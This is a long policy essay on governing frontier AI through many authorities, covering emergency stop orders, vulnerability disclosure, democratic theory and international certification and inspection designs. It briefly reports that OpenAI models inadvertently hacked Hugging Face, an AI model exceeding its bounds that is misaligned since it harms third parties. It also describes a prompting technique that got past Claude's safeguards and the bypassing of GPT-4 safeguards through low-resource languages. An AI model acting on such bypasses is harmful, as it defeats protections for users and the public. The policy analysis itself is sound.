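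National governments also act faster with powers they already have. President Trump ordered a voluntary testing scheme on 2 June 2026, and officials reportedly took until early August to finish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department had already used its existing power over exports to stop two models.

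But a single decision-maker can also be slow. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI didn't need any foreign government's agreement to stop its own models, yet it later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### June: one government acts for everyone

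Anthropic's two most advanced models were withdrawn after researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt one of them, Claude Fable 5, to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers had already spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards before its release on 9 June.

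The American government learned of Amazon's report and sent Anthropic an order, which arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, but the company still switched both models off for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

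The worldwide withdrawal came three days after release, but reversing the decision took eighteen days. The government allowed a set of American organisations to use the less restricted Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

In the meantime, Anthropic had tested whether other models could do what Amazon had reported. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the order removed two products from the market without removing the ability that had worried the government. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

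Even an authority that can act fast needs to know in advance what it is looking for. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the confusion on a lack of preparation. He told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Four months later, Conner wrote that it was still an open question which models the administration's unpublished framework covered.

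The order worked everywhere because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Khawam argues that export controls can also reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. For these models, the first authority has to act before the weights are published, and even a one-day delay may be too long.

### October: many parties repair PHP

Two flaws in the programming language PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026). Nobody could have fixed them with a single order, because an estimated 70% of websites use PHP and each operator has to update its own servers.

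Software maintainers handle such cases by coordinated disclosure, a shared rule that works without a central authority. People who know about a flaw keep the details private until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends that maintainers then release the fix, publish a warning and announce it widely, in that order. The method can fail if one person reveals the details too soon.

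That happened in October. The details leaked on the 20th, two days before the planned disclosure, and PHP released its fixes at about 14:00 UTC on the 21st. The Hacker News reported the first attempts to exploit the flaws on the same day as the fixes.

The maintainers released a fix a day after the leak, without orders from anyone, but only the website operators could install it. It helped that each operator could protect its own site without waiting for the rest, and that a slow operator mainly endangered itself and its users.

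Some central power can speed up the response to a threat, as it did with a flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. On 17 July 2026 WordPress released a fix and sent it out automatically, so many sites received it without their operators doing anything. Attacks began within about ninety minutes, judging by the title of UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*. Millions of sites were still vulnerable, according to Searchlight Cyber, the security company that had found the flaw. Automatic updates can cut the average delay from days to minutes, but the last operators to update can remain exposed.

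### December: a request to stop looking

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, presented a harder problem. Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered flaws in some of the encryption that protects the internet when their staff tested models that the companies had not yet released. Both companies told the American government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private talks that followed back to the summer.

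In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's main code-breaking agency, had asked both companies to pause this research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, added that Google had paused too. Reuters' sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

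Anthropic and OpenAI answered on 5 December with a joint statement that did not mention a pause (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They also stressed that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

The government's message was less clear. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts. A bank that read both notices could reasonably have been unsure how quickly it needed to act.

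Asking three companies to pause is quick, but repairing the problem requires almost every organisation on the internet to move to newer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more about the weaknesses than nearly anyone, have brought their own move forward by years and still do not expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Smaller organisations will probably take longer.

The pause also covers only companies that comply with Washington. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A Reuters source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese developers kept working, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the lead.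 The pause may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time well, but a pause in one country cannot last much longer than that country's lead.

### How quickly AI is improving

Delays do more harm when AI improves faster, and outsiders find it hard to tell how fast it is improving. In May 2026 the outside evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from AI-automated research was low, and judged that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording of its questions.

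METR also thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially. On its website, METR says the abilities models need for such research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

If AI progress became twice as fast, as much would happen in the 23 days that the last of five authorities needs as now happens in 46. Authorities would have to halve their delays just to avoid falling further behind. A rule that was quick enough when legislators wrote it might become too slow.

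When the pace of AI development is harder to measure, regulators also take longer to notice that it has changed. A regulator in Brussels or Tokyo that relies on a developer's own reports may not notice until the next model appears.

### Preparing the response in advance

Authorities can save time by deciding before an emergency what will count as one. With a trigger agreed in advance, they only have to establish whether an event meets the conditions, and the response follows. Anthropic proposed something of this kind after the June order, for techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on four criteria:

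- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

For the most severe cases, the company would begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same, so a government using this scale might not have ordered a withdrawal. But a developer that helps write the scale has a reason to define emergencies narrowly. Triggers also cover only dangers that somebody has foreseen and can measure, and METR's dispute with Anthropic in May shows that experts can disagree about the measurement.

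Delegated emergency powers are more flexible, because they let one official or a small panel decide for a larger group. The director-general of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee, and did so for Covid-19 on 30 January 2020. Delegation sped up this decision but not joint action. Governments did not have to follow the advice that came with the declaration, and many did little until March.

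An AI emergency panel would need the power to order a developer to stop, and governments would have to promise to enforce its orders. That power would need limits, such as written reasons, an early expiry date and a quick appeal to a court. Anthropic, an AI developer, supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. These limits add little delay if they apply after the stop has begun. But their strength depends on the court or government that enforces them, and officials who call everything an emergency could keep renewing a short order.

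Incident hotlines shorten the time between detection and decision. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents and brought it into force in about six months, so even a treaty can be quick when it requires little and a recent accident has alarmed everyone. For AI, Trump's June order set up a clearinghouse where federal agencies and companies can share software vulnerabilities.

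A hotline helps only if someone is willing to report the problem. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that, days after Trump's order, officials told the government's own AI testers to stop publishing their evaluations. When testers stop publishing, foreign authorities lose a source of warnings. Legal deadlines for reporting can also be too long. California allows 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which is longer than the average authority in the example takes to respond. Sharing reports more widely also increases the risk of leaks, as the PHP leak showed, because each extra recipient might talk.

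Mutual recognition of stop orders would do the most to speed up the last authority to act. Each authority would enforce a temporary stop issued by any other before completing its own investigation. If the other four need one day to adopt the first order, all five have acted after 3 days on average, instead of 23. Composer, the standard installation tool for PHP software packages, already does this in a limited way by refusing to install any version that a package's maintainers have listed as vulnerable.

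The drawback is that one authority's mistake would then bind all of them. Five authorities with a veto each would block 41% of safe models for the same reason. A government might also use a stop order to hurt a foreign competitor. Requiring a second authority to confirm the order would reduce both risks but raise the average delay before the first stop from 2 days to 4.5.

Another safeguard is to let a single authority's order take effect at once but expire after 14 days unless at least two others support it. In the example, two or more of the other four would have reached their own decision within 14 days in about 95% of cases. The first authority can still act quickly, and the others have time to correct it. This arrangement cannot recall an open-weight model, and it does not bind countries outside the agreement.

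### Fast mistakes

A central body that could stop a model everywhere within hours could also impose a mistaken ban just as quickly and widely. The June order came close to this, since it removed a product that Anthropic described as available to hundreds of millions of people, over a technique the company considered minor. If several authorities had decided separately, each with power only in its own jurisdiction, some users would have kept the model, and their experience would have helped show whether the danger was real.

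A developer can switch a hosted model back on after a mistaken stop, as Anthropic did on 1 July, but nobody can take back an open-weight model released after a mistaken approval. A common emergency body would therefore be safest if it could order short stops but could not approve a release on everyone's behalf, so that each authority kept its own power to refuse.

Even a short stop can do lasting damage when it takes a tool away from defenders. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The June order cut off the partners using Mythos 5 for defensive work, and the first to regain access waited two weeks. Cryptographers have a similar complaint about the NSA's request, which halted work at the leading American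 companies just when people most wanted to know which encryption was weak. An emergency body could avoid some of this harm by exempting trusted defenders from the first day, if governments had agreed on a list of them beforehand.

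## Would control by many authorities be control by humanity?

It would be in some respects and not in others, because "collective control" can mean three different powers:

- **Stopping:** people can prevent an outcome they reject.
- **Steering:** people can choose an outcome and bring it about.
- **Contesting:** people whom a decision affects can challenge it, with a fair chance of getting it changed.

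A system with many authorities can give people plenty of ways to contest decisions. It can stop only some outcomes, and it is worst at steering.

### Stopping, steering and contesting

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), the philosopher Philip Pettit compares citizens to a newspaper's authors and editors. They act as authors when they steer the government by electing representatives with a programme. They act as editors when they contest the government's actions, for example in court or through an opposition party. Electing representatives makes a government less likely to overlook a good policy, while contesting its actions makes its policies less likely to serve only a majority's selfish interests or a few insiders.

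An editor who prints an article unchanged shares responsibility for it, since she could have intervened. Writers also censor themselves when they expect her to object. Similarly, a regulator that never blocks an AI model may still have a lot of control if developers fix problems because they know it could block their models.

Authorities can stop some outcomes but not others. The US government could switch off Anthropic's hosted models everywhere in June 2026, but no authority can undo the publication of an open-weight model. Even when an authority can stop an outcome, the people affected may not share that power. A nurse in Nairobi who lost access to Claude Fable 5 that month had no part in the decision, so humanity did not control the model even though a government did.

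Steering the development of AI is harder still. Suppose most people in the world wanted developers to put medical research ahead of systems that replace workers. A hundred governments could each pay for medical research, and a few could tax automation, but none could set the balance for the world. That would depend on the combined choices of governments, companies and investors. Nobody would have chosen the result, though it might be a good one, as the fall in the price of solar panels was.

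Contesting decisions suits a divided system better, because someone one authority ignores can go to another. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe could try the European Commission, an American state, an insurer or a journalist. Pettit thinks this kind of control works where people agree on which considerations count, can see how officials decide and trust whoever hears the challenge. He is optimistic about international bodies, since the governments that create them can insist on a clear brief and open procedures. But he excludes any body that one country or group of countries dominates, which is a large exception because so much of frontier AI is in the United States and China.

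### Outcomes that nobody decided

The main objection to polycentric control is that separate decisions can together produce an outcome that no authority chose or would have accepted. This can happen even when each authority is careful and well informed about the others' current rules.

Suppose authority A limits how fast developers may train new models, and authority B checks models before release. A's limits fail to prevent a dangerous model 10% of the time, and B's checks miss 10% of the dangerous models that reach them. If these failures are independent, a dangerous model gets out 1% of the time, though both authorities would accept 2%.

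Authority A notices that authority B's checks are strict, so it permits faster training, which doubles the failure rate of A's own limits. In the same month, B notices that A's limits are strict, so it relaxes its checks to save developers time. Each has correctly predicted what would happen if the other changed nothing.

| Situation | A's limits fail | B's checks fail | Dangerous model gets out |
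|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| What A expects | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| What B expects | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| What happens | 20% | 20% | 4% |

The risk is now twice what either authority was willing to accept. Mutual adjustment may not correct this. If both respond to the new figure at the same time, both return to 10%, find the risk lower than necessary, and relax again, so the risk swings between 1% and 4%. If they take turns, it settles at 2%, but whichever authority moves first uses up the whole safety margin. The simplest fix is for each to tell the other before changing its rules and to say which of the other's safeguards it relies on.

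*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a related problem that better communication cannot remove. It first came up in courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Liability requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. A majority therefore accepts each condition, yet a majority also thinks the defendant is not liable.

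The paradox is even sharper in another of their examples, in which three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable.

| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the device work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
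| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should they give up the pay rise? | No | No | No | No |

If the group votes on the three questions and draws the logical conclusion, it makes a sacrifice that every member opposes. The same problem could arise for three countries considering a costly safety rule for AI. Suppose one international body decides how serious the danger is, another whether the rule would work, and a third whether countries can afford it. If each body follows the majority view on its question, together they could justify a rule that no country wants.

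List and Pettit prove that this is not a quirk of majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people judging connected questions, and any procedure that meets these conditions:

- It accepts every combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- It gives no member special weight.
- It treats every question alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on what members think about that question.

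No such procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. The case of authorities A and B is similar in that judgments that are reasonable individually can be unreasonable when taken together, but it is not strictly an example, because nobody was combining their judgments by a rule.

A group can avoid the theorem's result only by giving something up. Members might talk until they can be placed in a single order that, on every question, puts supporters on one side and opponents on the other. The median member's views then prevail and are consistent, but nobody can guarantee that discussion will produce such an order. Members might let one person decide, but then they no longer count equally. Or they might vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, but people often disagree about which questions are the premises.

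Countries could instead require a large majority for every answer. With three connected questions, more than two-thirds of the countries must agree, so a group of three would have to be unanimous. This prevents contradictions but leaves many questions unanswered. In AI policy, an unanswered question usually favors developers, because they can generally go ahead until somebody forbids it.

### Control as reliable correction

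A world authority would have the same problem. The theorem applies more directly to a world parliament or a board of governments than to scattered regulators, because such a body combines its members' judgments by a rule. It could also contradict itself over time. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A world AI agency could vote for faster training one year and cheaper release checks the next.

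The agency could avoid contradictions by giving its director the final say, but then its decisions would respond less to everyone else. It would still have one advantage over A and B, because the director would be responsible for noticing when two of its rules conflicted. A divided system has to give somebody that job. Whoever does it needs access to both sets of rules, but not the power to overrule either authority.

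A broader reply is that control does not require anyone to choose every outcome in advance. Most parliaments don't plan the price of bread or the number of dentists in each town, but voters can make them act if either goes badly wrong. On this view, people control AI if they can reliably notice harmful outcomes and correct them. Many authorities may be good at this. One argument for global democracy in *Global Democratization* is that democracies solve complex problems well because proposals and criticism can come from several directions.

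This is the best answer to the objection, but it has two limits. Correction comes too late for irreversible harms, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model. It also requires authorities to agree roughly on what counts as an error. If one government thinks AI is advancing too fast and another thinks it is advancing too slowly, each will treat the other's correction as a new mistake.

### Who answers, and to whom

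Correcting a mistake requires somebody to answer for it. In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2008) discusses what political theorists call the problem of many hands. When one body sets the goals, another writes the standards and a third enforces them, it seems unfair to blame the enforcer for rules it did not write, or the body that wrote them for poor enforcement.

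Black sets out three ways to assign responsibility. If each authority answers only for its own part, A and B can both show that they acted sensibly, and nobody answers for the 4%. If every authority answers for the whole, each has a strong reason to watch the other, but may take the blame for something it could not prevent. If one lead regulator answers for everyone, the public knows whom to blame, but the others have to answer to that regulator, which makes the system more hierarchical. A workable compromise might be for each authority to answer for its own rules and for its assumptions about the others' rules. A would then have to explain why it never asked B whether the checks would stay strict.

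Regulators also answer to several audiences. Black defines a regulator as legitimate if the people it governs, and those on whose behalf it governs, believe it has a right to govern. They may believe this because the regulator serves their interests, because they think its aims or procedures are right, or because they cannot imagine doing without it. Private regulators depend on this acceptance more than governments do, because they often have no legal power to make anyone obey.

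The audiences may want incompatible things. Companies tend to want experts on a regulator's board, while campaigners want wider representation. According to research that Black cites, the internet domain name coordinator ICANN kept changing its membership and procedures, partly to satisfy different critics, and ended up with little legitimacy in anyone's eyes. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, had to give up its blacklist of countries in return for help with enforcement from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

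An AI testing institute could easily end up in ICANN's position. Developers want it to keep their secrets, security agencies want it to hide dangerous findings, and the public wants to read the results. Developers may stop giving it access if it publishes everything, but if it publishes nothing, people have to take its word that a model is safe. Black warns that a regulator may ignore attempts to hold it to account, turn them to its own purposes or be destroyed by them.

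Having several authorities helps because one institute can test confidentially while another publishes. But different kinds of accountability cannot simply replace each other. An outside audit that might satisfy an investor worried about waste will not satisfy citizens who wanted a vote. *Calling Regulators to Account* adds that consumer panels with a legal right to speak for the public vary in capacity, and that it is hard for them to stay independent while being closely involved in a regulator's work.

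### People without levers

Malawi has no frontier developer or advanced chip factory, and its market is too small to matter much to a large AI company. Its people can still lose savings to a fraudster using a voice-cloning model, or lose work that companies abroad used to pay for. Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, argue that boardroom decisions often precede and outweigh those of parliaments, and that most countries have too little influence on the technology their citizens use. The political theorist David Held (2010), in *Cosmopolitanism*, similarly argued that global governance in general leaves out economically weaker states and therefore their entire populations.

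Whether these people have a right to a say depends on what gives anyone that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* distinguishes two common answers. One gives a say to everyone who has to obey a rule, and the other to everyone significantly affected by a decision. For example, a country outside the World Trade Organization does not have to follow the WTO's rules, but the tariffs the WTO regulates still affect that country's exporters.

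The American order of June 2026 applied directly to foreigners by barring them from using two models, so even on the narrower answer people in Malawi had a claim to be heard. A fraudster's victim has a claim only on the broader answer, which is harder to apply. *The boundaries of transnational democracy* (2011) objects that deciding who counts as affected is a political question, since it depends on a disputed theory of people's interests. That is a serious problem for drawing up a list of voters, but less so for a right to complain, because a court or panel can look at one person's harm at a time.

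Having a claim is different from being able to press it. McGinnis's point about unequal capacity to organise applies to countries as well as to companies and workers. Black expects a regulator to resist a group's demands when some or all of these are true:

- It does not depend on the group for its work.
- The demand does not fit its own aims or way of speaking.
- Agreeing would tie its hands.
- The group cannot put pressure on it.
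- Few others share the demand.
- The consequences of agreeing are uncertain.

Black's example was the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks far beyond its member countries. In 2008 its members came from a small group of mostly rich countries, and she suggested that it kept out India and China because all six conditions applied. The committee admitted both in 2009, after the financial crisis. This fits her explanation, because rich countries by then needed the large developing economies to help stabilise the world economy. No AI regulator is likely to need Malawi, so Malawi cannot expect a similar invitation.

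Smaller countries can bargain together, though their coalition may then depend on its largest member. They can also tie a demand to something a regulator already cares about. For example, they can present better AI in African languages as a safety measure, since a regulator might otherwise see it as a request for aid. In 2023, researchers at Brown University bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. Regulators in Washington or Brussels have their own reasons to care about this weakness, because anyone with translation software can exploit it.

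Pettit expects national governments to contest international decisions on their citizens' behalf, and campaign groups to help. But according to the encyclopedia, only about half of states are democratic, so many people cannot rely on their government to speak for them.

### A world parliament or linked local bodies

Held's answer was to give people a vote that does not depend on their country's power. In *Democracy and Globalization* (1997), he argued that because local decisions can now have effects across the world and distant events increasingly shape daily life, democracy has to operate at every level where people hold power. Archibugi and Held, in *Cosmopolitan Democracy* (2011), want citizens to take part in world politics independently of their own governments, as well as in democracy at local, national and regional levels.

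Held's model usually includes a world parliamentary assembly, stronger international courts and a constitutional rule of law. It has many layers of authority and stops short of a world government because states keep much of their power, as in Pogge's vertical division of sovereignty. But on any subject that states handed over to the assembly, its vote would decide the matter for everyone.

If such an assembly had 1,000 seats in proportion to population, Malawi would have about three, the United States about 42 and India almost 180. Malawians would at least gain a formal share in steering AI. Washington would refuse, probably because American companies train many of the leading models and the United States would have about 4% of the votes on them.

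Archibugi and Held admit that efforts to make world politics more democratic have had "very modest results so far". Critics say the model copies Western institutions, or that democracy is impossible without a people who feel they belong together. Valentini's *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* examines four versions of the second argument and rejects them all, but the lack of political will is harder to dismiss.

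*Directly-Deliberative Polyarchy* (Cohen and Sabel, 1997) proposes that the people who use or provide a service would meet and solve its problems themselves, giving reasons that the others can accept. Parents, teachers and neighbours might run a school this way. They would do this within a "polyarchy", which here means a system with free elections and basic political rights, as the political scientist Robert Dahl used the word, not Sah and Stiglitz's rule that one approval is enough.

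Each group must also compare its results with those of similar groups. If another group seems to do better, the first must learn from it or explain why the comparison is misleading. Legislatures set general goals, provide money and review the results, while government agencies help groups find useful comparisons. When someone challenges a decision, a court normally tells the group to reconsider it instead of writing a new one. If a school board required all lessons to be in English, the court would tell it to look at how other multilingual districts manage and to consider pupils' equal standing as citizens.

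The model works best where problems arise in many different places, conditions change quickly and a solution needs several kinds of organisation. It suits AI in schools and hospitals very well but suits the training of frontier models badly, because only a few companies train them and one inspectorate could visit them all. Still, the duty to explain decisions to other bodies would be useful at any level. If A and B had needed to give each other their reasons, they would have discovered that each was relying on the other.

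*Democratic Experimentalism or Capitalist Synchronization?* objects that Cohen and Sabel's approach neglects the protections of the rule of law and may not restrain economic power. This is a particular worry with AI because a developer would usually know far more about its product than the other participants. The model also relies on an elected legislature and courts to ensure that local groups include the right people, and neither exists at the global level. Cohen and Sabel later argued in *Global Democracy?* (2005) that administration beyond the state raises accountability problems unlike those that ordinary administrative law deals with.

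Held's model would do more for people whose countries have no leverage, because their votes would count equally whether or not their countries have AI chips. Cohen and Sabel's model could start sooner, because hospitals and cities can compare their results with others without a treaty. Cohen and Sabel's model also gives people a better way to contest and improve how others use AI near them, but hardly any say over which AI models exist.

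### A test for collective control

An arrangement of any kind, including a world authority, gives people collective control over a decision about AI only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. If enough people object, can somebody stop or reverse the outcome before the harm becomes permanent?
2. Does somebody check what the separate rules add up to, and answer for the result?
3. Can anyone who is seriously affected bring a challenge, wherever they live, to someone independent who can get the decision changed?
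4. Do these protections still work when the most powerful company or government involved wants to ignore them?

The test does not require anyone to have chosen the outcome, because almost no large society could pass if it did. A school's rule on homework chatbots can pass easily in a well-run democracy. The release of a hosted frontier model usually passes the first question but fails the third for a user in Malawi and probably the fourth for nearly everyone. A dangerous open-weight release fails the first question once the developer publishes the model. The second question would be the easiest for a world agency to pass. The agency might still fail the third and fourth if its strongest members ran it, or if it became too strong for anyone to correct.

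## What would still have to be decided in common?

Even if governments left most decisions about AI to many separate authorities, they might still need to make a few jointly for the whole world. Four functions are serious candidates for joint decision-making: a few prohibitions, verification and information sharing, dispute settlement, and an emergency stop. Proposals for carrying them out range from a purely advisory committee to inspectors who could have a data centre shut down.

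Each design has to cope with a government that refuses to cooperate. Suppose a developer has begun a six-month training run, and testing institutes in several countries think the finished model could help people make biological weapons. The government of the country hosting the run disagrees. It expects large economic and military gains from the run and refuses to halt it.

### Four candidates for the core

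A short list of shared prohibitions would keep one lax country from undermining everyone else's rules. It might ban training the most capable models without safety tests and publishing open-weight models that give serious help with weapons of mass destruction. Many other bad uses of AI don't belong on a world list. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest barring AI from criminal sentencing, for example, but each country can decide that for itself because its sentencing software hardly endangers people elsewhere.

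A ban needs little central power, because each government can write it into its own law. Governments would still have to update its definitions together, because a limit based on computing power goes out of date as training gets cheaper. R Street's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues that no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance. But rivals can evidently agree to a ban that nobody can check, since the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union broke it by secretly building an enormous biological weapons programme.

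Verification would show governments whether others are keeping the rules, so they need not race ahead out of suspicion. It requires access to large data centres, chip makers' sales records and sometimes the models themselves. The main obstacle is that this access could expose secrets. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) mention a belief that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency to discover technological secrets. To reassure governments that shared intelligence with it after the 1991 Gulf War, the agency let only a few staff see the material, had them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues think similar measures would help with AI but would not fully solve the problem.

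*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) limits verification to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It looks for checks that protect secrets but work even against a state determined to cheat. Whatever the rule, inspectors mostly need to identify which model, data and code a developer used, so that they can test them.

Governments could share information that is less sensitive much sooner. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues favour a global observatory that would assess risks and keep a database of incidents. The observatory could be a network of regional offices instead of a single institution.

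A procedure for settling disputes would have given Europeans a way to challenge the American export controls of June 2026. A tribunal would need jurisdiction that a government cannot refuse once a complaint arrives. It could enforce its rulings without police by authorising the injured countries to retaliate, as the WTO does.

Security would be the hardest thing to agree on. Trager and colleagues argue that trade law already allows countries to restrict AI products for safety reasons, unless the restrictions are arbitrary or disguised protectionism. But trade law also lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security. In 2022 the United States rejected WTO rulings against its steel tariffs, insisting that only it could judge its own security. States might accept binding decisions about certificates and test methods, but probably not about anything they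 call national security.

A common body could order an emergency stop, which governments would enforce on their own developers. This would deal with dangers that develop faster than the slowest authority reacts. Most governments would want the power to stop a rival's model without giving rivals the same power over theirs. Many might accept a short stop with a right of appeal, but the great powers would probably demand a veto. If the host in the example had one, it could block the order.

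### A committee or a framework

The weakest design is a coordinating committee. Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, compare it to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players but plays no instrument. The committee would collect existing rules and proposals, look for gaps and contradictions, warn of new problems and bring the parties together to negotiate. Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach (2022), in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, would place it in the G20.

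The committee could not give orders, so it would rely on the powers of other institutions. If a company publicly promises to follow a code of conduct, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat breaking that promise as consumer deception. Courts can use the code to judge whether a developer was careless. Insurers can make compliance a condition of cover, as some have done for companies that handle nanomaterials. Governments can refuse to buy from developers that ignore the code.

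After a refusal, the committee could publicise the foreign test results and urge customers and insurers to put pressure on the developer. That might work on a company that depends on foreign sales, but a developer funded by its government could carry on. States could easily accept such a committee because it would have no power to stop them.

Cihon and colleagues cautiously suggest something stronger, a modular framework organisation. States would belong to one organisation but could choose which of its agreements to join. Each agreement would start with a critical mass of the countries that matter for its subject. For military AI, Cihon and colleagues cite a proposal for separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them. Expiry dates and regular renegotiation would help keep the agreements current. They also warn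 that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it might survive and block better efforts.

A country hosting a dangerous training run might have joined the agreement on reporting incidents but not the one on halting training. It would still have to report incidents, and the reporting agreement would survive the dispute over the run, but the run would continue. An agreement on halting dangerous runs therefore has to include almost every country that could host one. A modular design, with separate agreements for separate issues, was meant to avoid the need for near-universal membership, but it can't do so for this danger.

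### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues want to make refusal expensive. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards and write them into national law.
2. Each country's own regulator licenses AI companies, large data centres and the development of frontier models.
3. The organisation checks whether the country's laws and enforcement meet the standards.
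4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries.
5. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries.

In the strongest version, a country has to adopt the trade restrictions to be certified itself. Each government would normally prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator, but here every member's law already requires the punishment, so governments would have to act together to avoid imposing it.

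Parts of this system already work in other fields. The United States can ban airlines from a country whose safety oversight falls short of international standards. The Financial Action Task Force evaluates countries' rules against money laundering, and Trager and colleagues report that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they concede that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. Governments can also reach agreement quickly, as in 1944, when 52 of them negotiated the main convention on civil aviation in about a month.

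Under the plan, national regulators inspect their own countries' developers, so secrets stay within each country. That should make the plan easier for states to accept than one that relied on foreign inspectors. Countries without experts could ask the organisation to carry out the inspections for them.

A small host that refused to halt the run would lose foreign markets and its supply of chips, so it would probably back down. A large host could bring down the whole system by refusing. Suppose five members have 40%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10% of the world market for AI products, and each stays only while the other members together have at least half. If the smallest leaves, the rest all have reason to stay. If the largest leaves, the remaining four have 60%. For three of them, the other members' combined share is now less than half, so they leave too, and the last has no partners. Trager and colleagues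 acknowledge the danger of such a cascade.

Certification has other gaps when a host government refuses to comply. Outsiders would get much of their information about the training run from the host's own regulator, which answers to that government. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so the host could avoid the rules by putting the project under its military. And the other members might hesitate to withdraw the certificate, because doing so would punish every AI company in the country for one training run.

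The organisation would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions deal with the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea define the models they regulate by a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. A certifier could judge the laws' results instead of their wording, but it would then need experts who could tell whether each jurisdiction's system works.

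### Inspectors in the data centres

An inspectorate for large-scale computing would not have to rely on the host's regulator. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements that control AI chips. Seven include on-site inspectors, four require an authority to approve training runs beforehand, and four include switches that can disable chips.

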